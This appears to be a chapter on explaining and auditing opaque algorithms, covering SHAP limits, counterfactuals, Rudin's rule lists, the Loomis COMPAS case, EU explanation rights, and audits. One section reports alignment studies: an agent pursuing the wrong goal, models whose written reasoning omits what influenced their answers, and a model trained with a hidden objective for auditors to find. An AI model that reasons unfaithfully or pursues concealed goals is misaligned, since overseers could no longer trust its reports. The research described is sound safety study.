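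Correlated features also cause problems for attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of them can make standard attribution fail even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If income and rent carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next a model that relies on rent. A ranking that stays the same across both runs is then wrong about one of the models. The only way to keep the ranking both faithful and stable is to leave the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

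Explanations based on Shapley values can also raise people's confidence without making their decisions more accurate, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found in a study of 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects further cases of misleading SHAP scores and notes that SHAP's popularity keeps growing. These methods are still useful for raising suspicions, as the newsgroup classifier shows, but someone then has to check those suspicions against the model or the data.

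### What would have changed the decision?

A loan applicant may care less about how a model works than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her the latter. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused but would have got the loan with £45,000.

Training adjusts the weights, but a counterfactual search keeps them fixed and looks for a new input x′, close to the original input x, that produces the desired output y′:

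minimise over x′, with λ as large as necessary: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model. The squared term penalises missing the target, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The distance d measures how much the applicant would have to change:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much that feature typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only a few features.

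For example, suppose the score is 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt, with both in thousands of pounds, and the lender requires 0.6. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 0.3. She could reach 0.6 by earning 45 or by clearing her debts. If the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt, the distance is 15/10 = 1.5 for the income change and 10/4 = 2.5 for the debt change, so the search changes income. With λ at 10, the penalty for missing the required score is so weak that the search stops at an income of 32.5. At 100 it reaches 43.75, and at 1,000 it reaches about 44.9.

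A loan applicant needs no technical training to use a counterfactual explanation, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its formula to provide one. Counterfactuals can therefore get around technical illiteracy and some of the effects of secrecy, but they don't explain how the model works.

Counterfactual explanations also depend heavily on how distance is measured. If the MAD for debt were 8 instead of 4, clearing the debts would have a distance of 1.25, and the same applicant would receive different advice. Both answers are true, so a lender that reports only one decides what she learns. Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals exist and suggest offering several.

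Some counterfactual explanations involve impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam results and race. With one distance measure, the search for counterfactuals produced a grade average of −1.6. With a better measure, the explanation for one black student was that she would get an average score if her exam result rose from 28 to 33.5 and she were white. She can't change her race, but the explanation reveals that the prediction depended on it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only some of the things the output depends on.

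The method treats features as independent, but changing one can affect others. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 loses her years with her current employer, so she may be refused again if the model favours long employment. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build, and because an applicant can still use the answer to spot errors in her data. These are good reasons to use counterfactuals to check a decision, but much weaker reasons to use them as advice.

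### Rudin's case for replacement

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining black boxes is the wrong project where decisions can seriously harm people. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misrepresents the model in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts every output may use different features from the model. For example, it may use race when the model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

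Her alternative for predicting rearrest within two years is this rule list:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a new rule has to reduce that share by at least one percentage point to be included.

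Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. The list may be unfair, since it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, but a defence lawyer can see that and object to it.

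Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would also have to address secrecy, because a simple model is still opaque to outsiders if the company won't disclose it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be such a model.

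### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing them improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did.

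Simple models' ability to match complex ones at predicting rearrest is weaker evidence in their favor than it looks. If the available records contain little information about who will be rearrested, a complex model has no further patterns to learn, so similar accuracy is unsurprising. Simple models can also be hard to interpret. Lipton describes a medical case in which linear models came close to neural networks only after experts had engineered the features so heavily that the inputs no longer made intuitive sense. Still, for tabular data, it seems reasonable to require sellers of black-box models to show that simpler models do worse.

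A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels won't identify a tumour. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks. One approach is to compare parts of an image with typical examples. This makes part of the process easier to follow, but a network still determines what counts as similar.

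Black boxes are even harder to replace for language tasks. Nobody has produced a short list of rules that can translate a contract or write a program, so a standard like Rudin's would still allow large language models.

### Large networks and hidden goals

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, treat opacity as a core safety problem. Developers judge a model largely by its behaviour in tests, but models with different internal goals can behave the same way in those tests. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a software agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Its success in training was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

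Moving the coin settled the question in a simple game. Developers of a general-purpose model can't try every situation in advance, and a capable system might behave well in tests because doing so served some other goal. They would therefore like to check by looking inside the model.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps between prompt and answer in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined one process that estimated the size of the sum with another that found its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

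Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can leave out important influences on the answer, which limits its use as an easier way to check the models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Developers have since released much stronger models, for which the percentages may differ.

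Samuel Marks and colleagues tried a more direct test the same year. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour as well as its internals, so the result is stronger evidence for giving investigators broad access than for any one method of interpreting a network's internals.

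## Can an opaque system be held to account?

The teams that found the language model's hidden objective had its weights and training data, but a defendant whose risk score helps send him to prison usually has neither for the model that scored him. A system is accountable when someone must justify its decisions and others can make that person correct them or answer for them. Not everyone has to understand the model, but a court, regulator or outside tester needs enough information to challenge it and the power to act on what they find.

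### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with a COMPAS assessment attached.

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments plan supervision and treatment. The program uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. A score describes how people with similar histories behave, so it isn't the probability that the defendant will commit a crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he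 ruled out probation. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process, because he couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also objected that the scores describe groups instead of individuals, and that they take gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

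On accuracy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected any mistakes in its 21 questions and answers, which included his 12 previous arrests. This check would catch a mistyped number of arrests, but not a formula that gave arrests too much weight. The court also couldn't determine how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted gender as a cause of crime, while the state said that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using gender was acceptable either way because it made the scores more accurate.

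The ruling does limit what judges may do with a score. They can't use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weighting of factors secret;
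- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its developers meant it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These warnings give judges reasons for caution but don't indicate whether a particular score is too high or too low, or by how much. The limits are also hard to enforce. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this as evidence that the score hadn't been decisive.

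Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court had refused without explanation.

### Testing COMPAS from outside

Two months before the ruling, ProPublica journalists had shown how much outsiders could learn about COMPAS without its formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores of people assessed before trial to later criminal records, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

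Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, now called equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these figures ignore the groups' different rates of reoffending.

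A formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 shows how large a gap those different rates can produce. For any group:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In ProPublica's data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if the share of people rated risky who reoffended and the share of reoffenders the score missed had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. It was actually about 1.9 times as high.

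*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The values of p above are therefore probably too high. But the error hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica found is real.

Other researchers asked whether the secret formula was worth protecting. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear model with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* identifies those features as age and the number of previous convictions. Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which four facts about a person, including age and prior arrests, predicted as well as COMPAS.

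Like Rudin's rule list, these results weaken the case for tolerating secrecy at sentencing, although they don't reveal how COMPAS works.

### Does European law require an explanation?

The European Union has tried to give people a right to information about automated decisions through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Articles 13 to 15 entitle that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

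*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create such a right. The paper compared the law with Burrell's three forms of opacity. Article 13 reduces secrecy somewhat by making companies tell people when and why they process data, and Article 12 addresses technical illiteracy by requiring plain language. The third form, the mismatch between how algorithms work and how people reason, remained, and the paper described it as a task for computer scientists.

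Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the right had no legal basis. Article 22 lets people demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but only recital 71 mentions explanations. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and guide its interpretation, but they aren't binding. The European Parliament had proposed a binding version, which the negotiators dropped. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to inform people when they collect the data, before any decision exists, so a company can describe only how its system works in general. Wachter and colleagues concluded that people had a limited "right to be informed", and that the right of access in Article 15 went no further.

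In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles argued that this distinction was too rigid. In their view, information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training. It should also enable her to do something, such as contest the decision or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They thought this amounted to a right to an explanation, whatever lawyers called it. They added that companies can't lawfully use a technology that can't meet the requirement.

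The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely took their side in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

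The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form that the person can understand, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

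Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this. A company that claims secrecy must now give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The regulator or court therefore does the job of Pasquale's trusted auditor. In Wisconsin, by contrast, neither the defendant nor the judges saw the formula.

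The European solution still depends on someone checking the company's account. A court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice didn't adopt this standard. CK may therefore receive a short explanation that she understands but can't test. For a neural network, the company may be unable to guarantee that its explanation is correct, because post-hoc methods can misdescribe a model even when nobody intends to deceive.

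### Recent enforcement and changes to the law

Regulators have begun to impose large penalties for unlawful automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

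The Dutch regulator punished Uber for making decisions without human involvement and for telling drivers too little about it. The regulator didn't have to determine whether anyone could explain the model. Rules about who decides and what they disclose are therefore easier to enforce against an opaque system than a duty to explain each output. But the delay is a serious weakness. A driver suspended in 2018 waited eight years for a decision that still isn't final.

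The word "solely" also limits the GDPR, because a company might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. The Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that calculating a score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, people can ask for an explanation when a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system significantly harms them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most types of high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and it applies even when a human makes the final decision.

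Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the obligations for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). It is debatable whether they also postponed Article 86. Under the wording that the European Commission proposed in 2025, the delay covers parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right took effect in August 2026 as planned. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so companies can argue that the right does not yet apply to any system.

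In November 2025, the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate package from the AI Act amendments. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Why seeing isn't governing

Rights to information leave the people affected to do much of the work of using them. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which such a right gives only the illusion of a remedy. They note that individual privacy rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. CK, for example, had to go through a regulator and several courts over a phone contract.

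Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a more general case in *Seeing without Knowing*, first published in 2016. They list ten limits of transparency. The most important is that exposing a harmful practice changes nothing if those responsible have the power to ignore criticism. Disclosure can also cause harm by revealing private information about vulnerable people, or it can turn into what Pasquale calls obfuscation. Even honest disclosure may not help people understand a system, since they often learn how it works by testing and changing it, not by looking at it. Systems also change, so a description can become outdated.

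Ananny and Crawford also doubt that the code is the right thing to look at, because an algorithmic system includes the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and act on the outputs. Loomis's case supports them. The formula was only part of the problem, because the prosecutor asked the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence even though the report included a warning that they weren't meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone.

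Transparency can still help people find faults. ProPublica's analysis, for example, depended on Florida's open-records laws. But someone must also have the authority to stop or change a system once others have found a fault.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes using two tools from cryptography to check a secret system without disclosing it. The aim is procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

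A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. An organisation publishes a short code calculated from its rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the organisation can't later produce a different rule that gives the same code.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which colour each ball is.

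A government agency could combine these tools to run a visa lottery:

1. Before the lottery, it publishes the code c = H(rule, s, r). H is the function that produces the code, s is a secret random number for the draw, and r is a string of random digits that stops people from guessing the contents.
2. After entries close and every entry has a fixed number, officials generate another random number in public, for example by rolling dice on live video.
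3. The rule combines s, the public number and each entry number into a result between 0 and 1. Results below 0.01 win, so each entrant has a 1% chance.
4. The agency sends each entrant the outcome with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule and secret number behind c produced it.

The agency can't change the rule once it knows who has applied. It can't choose s to favour a friend either, because the public number comes later. Entrants can check their own proofs, or use software from someone they trust, without learning the rule or s.

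The method addresses secrecy, and it would work in principle for a neural network, whose weights can be part of the committed rule. It doesn't make the network easier to understand or prove that the rule is fair. A rule that rejected everyone from one town would pass if the agency applied it consistently, and a faulty program would pass too. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had picked about 90% of the winners from people who entered in the first two days. A proof of regularity would have confirmed that this program ran as committed.

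Kroll and colleagues suggest that organisations also prove that their systems have specific properties, such as that a decision doesn't depend on an applicant's race. But someone must first choose the right property, because a rule that ignores race can still use a postcode that closely tracks it. The proof also can't show that the data about each person is true.

### What different audits can find

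Checking for unfair results requires an audit, a structured test by someone other than the system's operator. Christian Sandvig and colleagues compared five designs in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014).

| Design | Access needed | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The code, and for a learned model its weights and data | Forbidden features, programming errors | Code alone may not reveal how a learned model behaves |
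| User survey | Users willing to report their experiences | Patterns worth investigating | Unreliable memories, and no proof of cause |
| Scraping audit | Permission or ability to send many automated queries | How results vary with the query | Says little about how the system treats real users |
| Sock puppet audit | Fake accounts that differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the results | Fake users may not behave like real ones |
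| Collaborative audit | Many real people who run tests or share results | What actual users see | Volunteers may be unrepresentative |

Sock puppet audits, which use fake accounts, follow the same logic as tests for housing discrimination in which two people with similar finances but different skin colours ask about the same flat. Because the auditor controls how the accounts differ, a gap in their results is good evidence that the difference had an effect. Surveys can't provide such evidence. However, creating fake accounts or collecting data automatically may break a website's terms of service and expose researchers to legal risk.

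Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies how journalists investigate algorithms, distinguishes investigations by how much of the system a reporter can observe. Reporters who can control the inputs and see the outputs can vary one thing at a time. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* simulated visits to the Staples website from different places and found that prices appeared to depend on how close the customer was to a rival's shop. Reporters who see only the outputs have to reconstruct the inputs from other sources. In both cases, reporters can't tell from the results what the designers intended, so Diakopoulos recommends combining the tests with interviews. ProPublica's study doesn't fit neatly into any of the five designs. It used records of real decisions and could compare predictions with what people later did, which a sock puppet audit can't do.

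A recent audit of TikTok shows both what testing from outside can reveal and what it can't. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia before and just after the 2024 US presidential election. They had each account watch partisan videos, then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic ones. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side.

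The gap remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views and other measures of popularity, so the popularity of Republican videos is less likely to explain it. But they couldn't see the ranking model or the behaviour of real users it had learned from, so they couldn't tell whether an engineer's choice or a pattern in that behaviour caused the gap. Finding the cause would require TikTok's internal records and a regulator with the power to demand them.
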